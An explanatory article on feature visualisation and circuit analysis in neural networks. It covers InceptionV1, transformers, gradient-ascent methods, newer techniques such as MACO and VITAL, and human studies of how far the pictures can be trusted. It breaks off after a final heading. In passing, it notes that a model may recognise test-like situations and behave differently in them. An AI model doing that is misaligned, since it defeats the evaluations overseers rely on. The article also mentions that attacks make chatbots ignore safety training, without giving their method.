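# Feature visualisation and circuit analysis as tools for neural network transparency

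## What there is to inspect inside a neural network

Feature visualisation and circuit analysis are methods for studying what a trained neural network computes internally. Feature visualisation generates an input, usually an image, that strongly activates a chosen part of the network, to show what that part responds to. Circuit analysis traces how such parts combine to produce a behaviour. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains what a model does through its internal computations. Some researchers pursue it out of scientific curiosity, while others hope to use it to audit models for unfair treatment or dangerous behaviour by examining their computations as well as their outputs.

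Researchers need such methods because nobody writes a neural network's contents by hand. Engineers choose a structure and a training procedure, and the procedure then sets millions or billions of numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Anyone with the model's file can read every number, but working out what the numbers mean is hard.

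### Neurons, weights and gradients

A neuron is a small calculation. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. In many networks this function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces any negative total with zero:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

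A neuron's activation is the value it computes for a given input. Each connection into the neuron has a weight, and a high value on that connection excites the neuron if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations vary with the input.

Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the raw input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it. Without the nonlinear function, the network would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums, however many layers it had.

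A gradient is a list of derivatives, each measuring how much one quantity would change if another changed slightly. During training, a program computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to all its weights, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. Interpretability researchers often keep the weights fixed and use the same kind of calculation to find how a neuron's activation, or the final answer, would change if each pixel changed. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article that set out the standard methods for image networks, explains that a program can adjust an image step by step until a chosen neuron responds strongly, because networks are generally differentiable with respect to their inputs.

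### InceptionV1, the standard specimen

Most of the early work used convolutional networks, which process images. A convolutional layer holds many small sets of weights, called filters, and applies each one at every position in the image. A filter that detects vertical edges can therefore detect them anywhere in the image. Each filter's outputs form a grid called a channel, with one activation for each position. Every cell of the grid is technically a separate neuron, but all the cells in a channel share their weights and detect the same thing in different places, so researchers usually treat the whole channel as one unit and often call it a neuron.

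Interpretability researchers have examined InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, most closely. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, designed it for that year's ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million examples. Their entry won with an error rate of 6.67%, counting an error when the correct category was not among the program's five best guesses. The team achieved this by averaging the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each photograph. A single network given one crop had an error rate of 10.07%, and interpretability researchers study a single network of this kind.

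InceptionV1 takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and has 22 layers with weights, about 6.8 million weights in total. Most of the weights are in nine modules, which the interpretability literature labels mixed3a to mixed5b, or 3a to 5b. Each module runs filters of several sizes side by side (1×1, 3×3 and 5×5), along with a pooling path that keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and then joins the results into one stack of channels. Further pooling steps between the modules shrink the grid from 28 by 28 cells in module 3a to 7 by 7 in module 5b. Module 4e outputs 832 channels on a grid of 14 by 14, so its 832 detectors produce 163,072 activations for every image. The nine modules together output 5,488 channels, few enough for a team to inspect one by one.

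Neurons in early modules depend on only a small patch of the image and those in late modules on much more of it, so the channels respond to different things at different depths. The opening picture of *Feature Visualization*, which Koop (2021) reproduces in the lecture slides *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, labels these as edges in the first layer, textures in 3a, patterns in 4a, parts of objects in 4b and 4c, and whole objects in 4d and 4e.

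InceptionV1 is long obsolete as a classifier, but researchers still use it because so many people have already mapped parts of it. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, used it to study whether the parallel branches of a module learn different kinds of features.

### Transformers

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude have a different structure, the transformer. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. From then on the model keeps one running vector for each position in the text. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it, in two steps:

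h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer and h″ is the stream as it leaves. Barez and colleagues, who give these equations, leave out a rescaling step for simplicity. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the final vector equals the original token vector plus the layers' contributions. An investigator can therefore split the final vector into the contributions of individual components. However, later components compute their contributions from the output of earlier ones, so deleting one component usually changes what later ones add.

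Attention carries information between positions through several heads working in parallel. For every position, a head computes three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at other positions by multiplying them entry by entry and summing, which gives a score for each pair. The softmax function turns these scores into positive fractions that add up to one. The head then averages the values using these fractions, multiplies the result by another set of weights, and adds it to the residual stream. A high score between two positions therefore means that the head copies much of its information from one to the other.

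The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the transformer's neurons.

The nonlinear function acts on each of those neurons individually, which gives some reason to expect individual neurons to mean something. No operation singles out individual entries of the residual stream, so its coordinates could be rotated, and the neighbouring weights adjusted to match, without changing the computation. Researchers who study the residual stream therefore look for meaningful directions, which are weighted combinations of many entries.

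After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities for the next token. InceptionV1 ends the same way, with one logit for each of its 1,000 categories.

### Three questions for an inspector

If InceptionV1 labels a photograph "Siberian husky", an inspector might use a saliency method to find out which part of the photograph mattered. The simplest method computes the derivative of the husky score with respect to each pixel and displays the large values as a heat map. The map might highlight the dog's head, but it would not show whether the network relied on the shape of the ears, the facial markings or the texture of the fur, since all of these occupy the same pixels. Barez and colleagues likewise note that a saliency map can highlight influential regions without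 showing how the network represents them and uses them across its layers. They also cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, which found that some saliency methods are insensitive to the network's parameters. Maps from these methods would look much the same if the parameters were different, so they are poor evidence about the parameters.

An inspector could instead pick one unit and ask what it detects in general. Feature visualisation starts from this question. The unit stays fixed and the image changes, typically from random noise into something that activates the unit strongly, so the result describes the unit and has nothing to do with any particular husky. (The terms have not always been so tidy. As *Feature Visualization* notes, some older papers used its title phrase for saliency methods.)

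To explain how the units together arrive at "husky", we need to know how they are connected as well as what each one detects. For a dog-head detector, this means finding out which earlier detectors feed it, with what weights, and how it affects the final score. These detectors and their connections form a circuit, which is a subset of the network that carries out a particular computation.

Output tests can partly answer the saliency question. The inspector can cover part of the photograph, run the network again and see whether the husky score drops. Output tests fall short on the other two questions, as a small example shows. Two networks each take inputs *a* and *b*, which are either 0 or 1, and output 1 when exactly one input is 1. The first adds the hidden neurons max(0, *a* − *b*) and max(0, *b* − *a*), which detect "*a* without *b*" and "*b* without *a*". The second has the hidden neurons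 max(0, *a* + *b*), which counts the inputs that are 1, and max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), which detects when both are 1. It subtracts twice the latter from the former. Both networks are correct on all four input combinations, so no test on those combinations can tell them apart. If both inputs are set to ½, however, the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs 1.

Large models have the same problem and can behave unexpectedly in far more ways. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can have identical test results even if one uses features that hold up in new conditions and the other uses shortcuts that fail. They add that tests can show that a model has a capability but never that it lacks one, and that a model may learn to recognise test-like situations and behave differently in them. Output testing is still necessary because it is fast, takes few resources, and works without access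 to the weights, which outside investigators often lack.

### From activation maximisation to language models

*Feature Visualization* credits Erhan and colleagues with introducing its core idea, activation maximisation, in 2009. This means changing an input until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus instead worked backwards from real images. Lee (2022) explains in a set of lecture slides that they ran an image through the network up to some layer, set all the activations there to zero except one, and approximately inverted each operation to get back to pixels. They found edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in the deeper ones. In 2015 Mordvintsev and colleagues released DeepDream, which alters an image to amplify whatever a whole layer already responds to, and its strange pictures attracted wide attention. The online journal *Distill*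 published *Feature Visualization* in 2017 and, in 2020, *Zoom In* by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, the essay that turned circuits into a research programme. Researchers soon applied the approach to transformers. In 2022 they described attention heads that help a model learn from patterns within its prompt, and in 2023 they described a circuit that picks the right name to complete a sentence. By mid-2024 they were extracting features from language models with billions of weights, using auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders.

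### The three claims of *Zoom In*

Much of this work rests on three claims from the 2020 essay: that neural networks consist of features people can understand, that weights connect these features into circuits people can also understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues call these claims "deliberately speculative" and compare them with three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, and the third proved badly wrong.

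The essay defines a feature as a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear. It claims that each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations of a layer, often a single neuron. Its main evidence came from thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, and its most carefully argued case is curve detectors. It acknowledges that the research community was divided. Sceptics had argued that image networks respond mainly to texture or to patterns that people cannot see, and that earlier researchers had misread seemingly meaningful neurons. The essay also reports a major obstacle in polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Six years later, Barez and colleagues judge that some concepts do correspond to directions, but that there is substantial evidence against the stronger view that all of them do.

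The claim about circuits follows naturally if the claim about features holds. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer, so someone who knows what two connected neurons detect should be able to make sense of the weight between them. Olah and colleagues stress that such an account is falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. But a statement about a dozen neurons can be rigorous and still cover very little of what a model does, and they offer only the hope that, with enough effort, such statements will add up to an account of the whole model. In language models, the parts of a circuit may also be larger, such as entire attention heads or MLP layers.

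"Zoom In" describes its evidence for the third claim, universality, as "anecdotal". It reports finding a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, in several image networks with different designs, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. It is hard to show that two networks contain the same feature, because different detectors, such as one for fur and one for dogs' bodies, will respond to many of the same photographs. Barez and colleagues separate a weak form of universality, in which networks arrive at similar algorithms, from a strong form, in which their internal representations also converge. They find support for the weak form and much less for the strong one, partly because measures of similarity between representations have proved fragile.

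The first two claims could be true even if universality is false, but the work would be much less efficient because lessons from one network might not carry over to the next. Researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and, as Olah and colleagues write, hope that those models stop changing every year.

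## How feature visualisation makes a picture of what a unit responds to

In the 1950s the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat one image after another while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at a particular position and angle. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) compare feature visualisation to this experiment in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. The search is easier in an artificial network because a program can compute how each pixel affects a unit and build an image from scratch that activates it strongly.

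### The objective and the loop

The method searches for the image x* with the highest score on an objective:

x* = argmax over x of [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here a(x) is the chosen unit's activation for image x, R(x) is a penalty that is large for unnatural images, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. "Argmax" means the image at which the quantity in brackets is largest. The network's weights stay fixed. No formula gives x* directly for a real network, so a program climbs towards it, a procedure called gradient ascent:

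1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and compute the gradient of the activation with respect to every pixel.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Regularise, which means lowering the penalty or, in some versions, blurring the image slightly.
5. Repeat until the activation is high enough or the steps run out.

Suppose an image has only two pixels and the unit computes a(x) = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂). Doubling both pixels doubles the activation, so there is no best image unless something limits the pixel values. Here we require x to have length 1 (x₁² + x₂² = 1) instead of using the penalty. The best image then points in the same direction as the weights (3, 4). It is (0.6, 0.8), with an activation of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

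A program might start at (1, 0), where the activation is 3 and the gradient is (3, 4). A step of size 0.1 leads to (1.3, 0.4), which has a length of 1.36. Dividing by that length gives (0.956, 0.294), where the activation is about 4.04. The next two steps raise it to 4.56 and 4.80, and later steps approach 5. If the program had started at (−1, 0), the ReLU's output and the gradient would both have been zero, so the image would never have changed. Maximising the total before the ReLU avoids this problem.

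### One run finds one preferred input

Now let the unit compute a(x) = max(x₁, x₂), with the length still fixed at 1. Two images, (1, 0) and (0, 1), give the highest activation, which is 1. If the program starts at (0.8, 0.6), the first pixel is larger, so the gradient is (1, 0) and every step increases the first pixel. The program ends at (1, 0) and misses (0, 1). Anyone who saw only this result would conclude that the unit detects the first pixel.

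Many units in real networks also have several kinds of preferred input. Restarting from other random points would be enough to find both of the two-pixel unit's preferred inputs. But Nguyen and colleagues note that on real networks, runs from different random images often converge to similar pictures.

*Feature Visualization* therefore optimises several images together and adds a diversity term, which rewards them for being different. For two images x and y in the example, the objective could be:

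max(x₁, x₂) + max(y₁, y₂) − μ cos(x, y)

The cosine similarity, cos(x, y), is 1 for images that point in the same direction and 0 for images at right angles. The strength of the term is set by μ. Two copies of (1, 0) score 2 − μ, while the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) scores 2, the maximum if pixels cannot be negative. For real images, the article compares Gram matrices, tables of how strongly each pair of channels is active at the same positions. Moving a texture to another part of the image barely changes this table, so the program has to find images that differ in other ways.

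The diversity term helped to interpret unit 143, a channel in module 4a of InceptionV1. A single run produced something like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves. With the diversity term, some of the pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the channel responds mainly to fur texture. Photographs that activated the channel, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur, broadly supported this.

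The diversity term can also add irrelevant details to a picture just to make it differ from the others, and the eyes in some pictures may be an example. Nguyen and colleagues leave open how different the pictures should be and how to measure the difference.

### Why the basic method produces noise

Without a penalty, the loop usually produces something like television static, which the unit still responds to strongly. This is partly because images have so many pixels. A colour image for InceptionV1 contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. If a unit added these up with weights of average size 0.01, changing each number by 0.01 in the right direction would raise the activation by about 15. Each change is too small to see, and together they need not form any recognisable shape. Adversarial examples work because of the same weakness. They are photographs with changes that people barely notice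 but that cause a classifier to give a different answer.

The network's structure also adds patterns to the image. *Feature Visualization* links these patterns to filters and pooling steps that move more than one pixel at a time. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers every second pixel twice and the others once, so the gradient tends to be stronger at the pixels covered twice and leaves a checkerboard. The article says its team did not fully understand why the noise forms.

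The most direct remedy is to penalise high frequencies, meaning rapid changes from one pixel to the next. The penalty R(x) can be the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Alternatively, the program can blur the image at every step. In the first two-pixel example, a very heavy penalty on the difference between pixels would move the optimum from (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.71, 0.71), which lowers the activation only from 5 to 4.95. But frequency penalties suppress real edges along with the noise. If the unit were an edge detector, such as ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the same penalty would force the pixels to be equal and the activation would fall to zero.

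Another remedy is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random before each step. A noise pattern that depends on exact pixel positions no longer activates the unit when it moves by a pixel or two, but a curve or an eye still does. For most of its pictures, *Feature Visualization* ran 2,560 steps. Before each one, it shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

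The article combined these random changes with optimisation in Fourier space. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations of light to fine grain, and the program adjusts the waves instead of the pixels. It also rescales them so that all frequencies have equal energy, which stops fine grain from growing faster than broad shapes. In principle this changes only the path of the optimisation, not which images are best, but a different path can end at a different local optimum. The article reports much better pictures but does not establish whether the change only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser.

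These remedies mostly correct local detail. Nguyen and colleagues show that a picture for "bell pepper" may still contain several scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper. It is unclear whether the network never learned the overall shape or adding more shiny green skin was just an easier result for the optimiser to reach.

### Learned priors and dataset examples

A stronger remedy is to use a second network to generate the image. In a method described by Nguyen and colleagues, an image generator G turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into a realistic picture, and the program searches for the code that maximises the unit's activation, a(G(h)). The pictures look far more natural because the program can produce only images that the generator can make. This also makes it hard to know which details come from the network under study and which come from the generator.

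Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on photographs with their colour channels swapped. The generator's pictures for this classifier also had swapped colours, so the generator had not simply imposed the colours of ordinary photographs. This result is reassuring about colour but gives little evidence about shapes or backgrounds.

Their survey also combines the remedies in a single update rule. Each step adds a push towards images that activate the unit, a push towards images that are likely to occur, and optionally some random noise for variety. Leaving out the second push treats every image, including static, as equally likely. The remedies then differ mainly in how well they model the images that occur.

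Dataset examples avoid this modelling because they are real images. A program runs a large collection of photographs through the network and keeps those that activate the unit most, often the top nine. It can also collect weaker examples to show the unit's full range. However, the top nine may all be of one kind when the unit responds to several. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* also points out that if the top photographs all show a dog with a tennis ball, nobody can tell whether the unit responds to the dog, the ball or both. Optimisation can separate the two because the program can draw a ball without a dog.

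Generated pictures and dataset examples therefore work best together, because researchers can use one to form a hypothesis and the other to test it. For example, Nguyen and colleagues generated images that made a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and the images showed branches but no birds. They then edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network still described a bird.

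### What to maximise

The same loop works for several targets:

| Target | Quantity to maximise | What the picture shows |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | one channel's activation at one position | the preferred pattern at that position |
| Channel | the sum of its activations over all positions | the pattern, usually repeated across the image |
| Layer | the sum of its squared activations | whatever the layer already responds to, amplified |
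| Class | the logit, or the probability after softmax | the evidence for that category |

*Feature Visualization* used channels as the target for most of its pictures. DeepDream targets a whole layer and maximises its squared activations. The gradient of a squared activation is proportional to the activation, so the units that are already active have the most influence on the next step. Repeated steps therefore turn a faint resemblance to an eye into a recognisable eye.

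*Feature Visualization* reports that maximising a class's logit produced better pictures than maximising its probability. A program can raise the probability of "husky" by suppressing the evidence for every other class, without drawing a better husky. Nguyen and colleagues suspect a numerical problem instead. The gradient of a probability contains the probability as a factor, and with 1,000 classes this is around 0.001 at the start, so the image barely changes. Taking the logarithm of the probability removes the factor, and they report that this works well. *Feature Visualization* reports that an equivalent calculation worked no better than using probabilities directly. However, an image that maximises the logit for "hartebeest" will probably also raise the logit for "impala", a similar antelope, so it may not show what distinguishes the two.

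The target can also be a combination of units. *Feature Visualization* added a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics and produced a black-and-white mosaic. Activation atlases arrange pictures of many such combinations on a map.

### What the pictures of InceptionV1 showed

*Feature Visualization* made pictures for every channel in InceptionV1's nine modules, and they followed the progression from edges to whole objects described earlier. For example, unit 97 in module 4a responds to several kinds of curve, and unit 9 in module 5a responds to several kinds of ball. Unit 484 in module 4d responds most strongly to wheels, and minimising its activation produces something like eyes. Other channels fit no single description, such as one in module 4e that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

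People assigned these names by looking at the pictures, so they may have seen the order they expected. But another method also supports the progression. *Learned Features* describes work from 2017 by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, who compared channels with images in which people had labelled colours, textures, parts and objects, mostly pixel by pixel. In several networks, they found channels that matched colours and textures in lower layers, and parts and objects in higher ones.

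The order is consistent with the network building textures out of edges and objects out of parts, but the pictures alone cannot establish this, because they show each channel separately and leave out the weights between channels. *Learned Features* adds that many pictures match no concept people have a word for. There are also many images to look at. InceptionV1 alone requires more than 50,000, counting pictures for both the positive and negative directions and four photographs for each.

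### Deeper networks and vision transformers

The 2017 recipe works poorly on many newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied it to a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The resulting pictures had far more fine grain than natural photographs.

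MACO goes further than rescaling the waves. Each wave in the Fourier description has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet photographs and optimises only the phases, so fine grain cannot build up and the program needs no λ. This choice relies on experiments showing that people recognise objects mainly from phase.

Fel and colleagues showed pictures generated for three networks to six other classifiers. Depending on the pair of networks, the classifiers recognised the intended category in 48–97% of the MACO pictures and 20–64% of those from the 2017 recipe. Fel and colleagues also tested 174 people, some of whom saw generated pictures for a unit. The participants then looked at two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. People who saw MACO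 pictures did significantly better than people who saw the older kind, who did not differ significantly from people who saw no generated pictures. The study covered only output units, so it does not show how much the pictures help with units inside a network.

MACO's advantage may depend on the network and settings. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, ran it on ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, and found that ResNet50 classified only 29% of the resulting pictures as intended. Their own method adjusts an image until its activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real photographs of the category, or of image patches that strongly activate the unit. It does not try to maximise activation. ResNet50 classified 99.9% of these pictures as intended. CLIP, a separate model, recognised 67%, close to its 69% for real photographs.

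These scores are impressive, but VITAL starts from real images of the right category, so its pictures ought to resemble them. It can also copy incidental features the images share, such as the grass behind many animals. To reduce this problem for units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit.

In vision transformers, the clarity of the picture also depends on which units are visualised. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) got mostly high-frequency patterns from queries, keys and values, but clear pictures from the neurons in the MLP. They suggest that the model packs too many concepts into the 768 numbers of a query or key, while the 3,072 MLP neurons give it more room. The clearer results fit the earlier argument for expecting individual MLP neurons to mean something.

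Their pictures showed the same progression as in InceptionV1, from textures to parts to objects. The progression could have differed, because even the first layer of a vision transformer can combine information from the whole image. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) also reports colours and patterns in early layers and objects in late ones. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, have since applied a single procedure to the intermediate layers of both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

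*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that early-layer features are often active in only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, so a whole photograph reveals little about what they respond to. It uses the most active patches as dataset examples instead.

Recent work has also returned to learned priors, now with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *DEXTER* (2025) optimises a text prompt so that the image generator Stable Diffusion draws something that activates the chosen neurons. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that a prompt cannot express everything a unit responds to, and use the activation to steer the diffusion model directly. They want a range of images instead of a single extreme one, and define it by the distribution:

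q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βa(x))

Here p(x) is how likely an image is to occur naturally, and β sets how strongly activation counts. With β = 1, if two images are equally natural and one has an activation 3 higher, that one is about 20 times as likely to appear. The formula has no cutoff, whereas a search for dataset examples above a threshold tends to return many that barely pass it. Zhou and colleagues tested their method on the vision transformer DINOv3. A diffusion model stands in for p(x), so its biases can still influence the pictures.

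*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies the technique to image generators, using optimisation to visualise features inside diffusion models.

### Why text is harder

Gradient ascent works on images because a pixel's value can change by a tiny amount. Words are discrete, so the word "dog" in a text cannot be changed slightly towards "wolf" in the same way.

A program can still adjust the vectors that represent tokens, but the result usually matches no actual token. Suppose the best vector for a unit is (0.6, 0.8), with an activation of 5 as in the first example, and the only tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The nearer token, (0, 1), has an activation of 4. The drop in activation can be much greater in a real model. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, cite a 2018 attempt on the language model BERT in which replacing the adjusted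 vectors with the nearest tokens could leave very low activations.

Some early experiments on smaller models did succeed. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018) optimised five-word phrases and found that a neuron for the word "race" responded to both horse racing and motorbike racing. A search through a collection of texts had found only horse racing.

Many newer methods borrow from attacks that make chatbots ignore their safety training. The methods start with a short prompt and use the gradient to estimate which token swaps would raise the activation. They then test a sample of those swaps, keep the best and repeat. Thompson and colleagues add a penalty for text to which a language model assigns low probability, which corresponds to λR(x) for images. They studied a neuron in the language model Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e." They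 found that "i.e. for example" and the misspelling "exmaple" also activate it strongly, though few texts contain either. But the search was unreliable. The highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs from different starting points.

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) made the search more reliable by first building several promising prompts token by token and then improving them by swapping tokens. They tested this method on 486 features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Its activations were higher than the standard swapping method's on 70% of the features and higher than those of Thompson and colleagues' method on 79%. Three raters, one of them a co-author, also found its prompts easier to interpret.

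Thompson and colleagues argue that without a fluency penalty, prompts turn into gibberish that is hard for people to interpret, but Cardoso and colleagues added such a penalty to the standard swapping method and found no significant improvement in the ratings. Prompts with higher activations tended to be easier to interpret even when they were not fluent, perhaps because the relevant word stood out among the nonsense. Their test used sparse autoencoder features, which tend to have a single meaning, so the result may not hold for ordinary neurons.

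Computing time is another obstacle. Each optimisation run took Cardoso and colleagues about 80 seconds on one graphics processor, so covering the roughly 16,000 features of a single autoencoder would take about 15 days. A search for dataset examples runs the model over a collection of texts once and records the strongest examples for thousands of features. Optimisation takes less time only when a researcher wants to study a few features.

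For large surveys of language models, dataset examples have therefore largely replaced generated inputs. Researchers often give the examples to another language model, which writes a short label for each unit, and then score how well the label predicts the unit's activations. These labels miss anything the texts leave out, so a label based on the search results for the "race" neuron would have mentioned horses but not motorbikes.

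## Whether the pictures can be trusted

A clear picture can still mislead in two ways. People may be unable to predict from it when the unit will respond, or it may show something that activates the unit but has little to do with how the unit responds to photographs. Researchers have tested the first in experiments with people, and the second by comparing how networks process generated pictures and photographs.

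### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could predict the responses of channels in InceptionV1. Participants saw two photographs and had to pick the one that strongly activated a channel. The other activated it very weakly. To help them choose, they were given nine reference images that strongly activated the channel and nine that did the opposite. These images were either generated with the 2017 recipe or photographs from ImageNet.

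The ten participants were right in 82% of trials with generated pictures and 92% with photographs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds sooner. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the scores were 72% and 91%. Participants with experience of convolutional networks did no better than those without. Channels hand-picked for their clear pictures were not significantly easier than random ones, so the researchers doubt that selective publication has made the method look much better than it is.

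Borowski and colleagues argue that it is fair to compare the two kinds of reference image on a test that uses photographs, because people usually want to understand how a network handles photographs. Supporters of feature visualisation had also claimed that optimisation isolates what a unit responds to, which should have been an advantage in this test. The experiment used the most and least activating photographs to make the task as easy as possible, so its scores are closer to an upper limit than to typical performance.

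### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Generated pictures are supposed to separate things that occur together in dataset examples, such as a dog and its tennis ball. If they do, people who have seen them should be able to predict how hiding part of a photograph changes a unit's activation.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with 323 crowd workers. They made two copies of photographs that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square in each copy. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants chose the copy they thought activated the channel more.

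People who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, and people who saw generated pictures were right 67% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 68%). Accuracy was also 66–67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and generated pictures, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. People scored above 50% without references because they can often guess that hiding the main object matters. A simple rule, choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered, scored 63% without any information about the channel, about four percentage points below people who saw generated pictures.

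Careless answers probably don't explain the low scores, since two of the researchers took the test themselves and did only 1–6 points better than the crowd workers. The task itself may be partly responsible, because a large square that hides an eye also hides much of the face. Scores also tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

The MACO experiment used the same task. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that both the network and the type of picture significantly affected how often people chose correctly, so a gain on one network may not carry over to another.

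Other recent studies have mainly tested whether people can tell what a picture shows. Görgün and colleagues had 58 participants judge and describe pictures, some of which they described without any hint of the intended content. The median similarity score for these descriptions was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the methods it was compared with. Zhou and colleagues had four people and two AI models rate pictures of 100 sparse autoencoder features without telling them which method had made each picture. The researchers' own method scored higher than MACO. These methods make pictures clearer, but raters can agree on what a picture shows even if the unit responds to something else in photographs.

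### Whether newer models are easier to understand

Larger networks might be easier to interpret because they have more units, so each feature could have its own. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine networks with the two-photograph task. The largest network had 89 million weights, about 13 times as many as InceptionV1, the smallest. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed all the quality checks.

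With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Larger networks and those trained on more data did no better, and the newest designs did slightly worse than InceptionV1. Photographs were more useful than generated pictures for all nine networks, even the one trained to resist adversarial examples, whose generated pictures were more helpful than those of most other networks.

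Even the 80% depended on an easy test. For two networks, the researchers replaced the most and least activating photographs with slightly less extreme ones, from around the 99th percentile of activation on the strong side. Scores fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with generated pictures. Activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, so the new photographs probably did not belong to a different kind of response. People had learned what a unit's strongest inputs looked like but little about how it responded to others.

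The two-photograph task also has a flaw. Participants see weakly activating references too, so they can sometimes find the answer by elimination. If the weak references show corn, a photograph of corn is probably the wrong choice. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by replacing the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the range, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants should have scored 50% if the weak references didn't help them, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 had scored higher in the 2023 study, with 83% against 80%, but ViT-B/32 scored further above its baseline.

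Small differences between networks on this task are therefore poor evidence. The advantage of photographs over generated pictures is better supported, because Borowski and colleagues also found it when they left out the weak references. With a single strong reference, people scored 73% when it was a photograph and about 65% when it was a generated picture.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two other tasks. Their 377 participants either clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new photograph, or described the feature in words. The features had been extracted from six vision transformers using sparse autoencoders. On the clicking task, where 50 is chance, a transformer trained to classify ImageNet scored 86, and four general-purpose models of similar size scored between 71 and 80. People were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2, one of these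 four, even though it had the lowest clicking score, which suggests that a feature can seem clear to people who have misunderstood it.

Across the six models, features were easier to interpret when they were active in a small part of the image. A model's accuracy did not predict how interpretable it was, but with only six models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Participants saw a MACO picture, nine photographs and heat maps together, so the results do not show how much the generated picture helped.

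*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) gives a partly different account. It computes scores for how clear and how varied a unit's examples are, and checks them against human judgements. The scores differ greatly between models and are usually lower for vision transformers and for the smaller, less accurate convolutional networks. Among convolutional networks, better performance may therefore go with easier interpretation, though this seems to depend on how interpretability is measured.

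### A network altered to show false pictures

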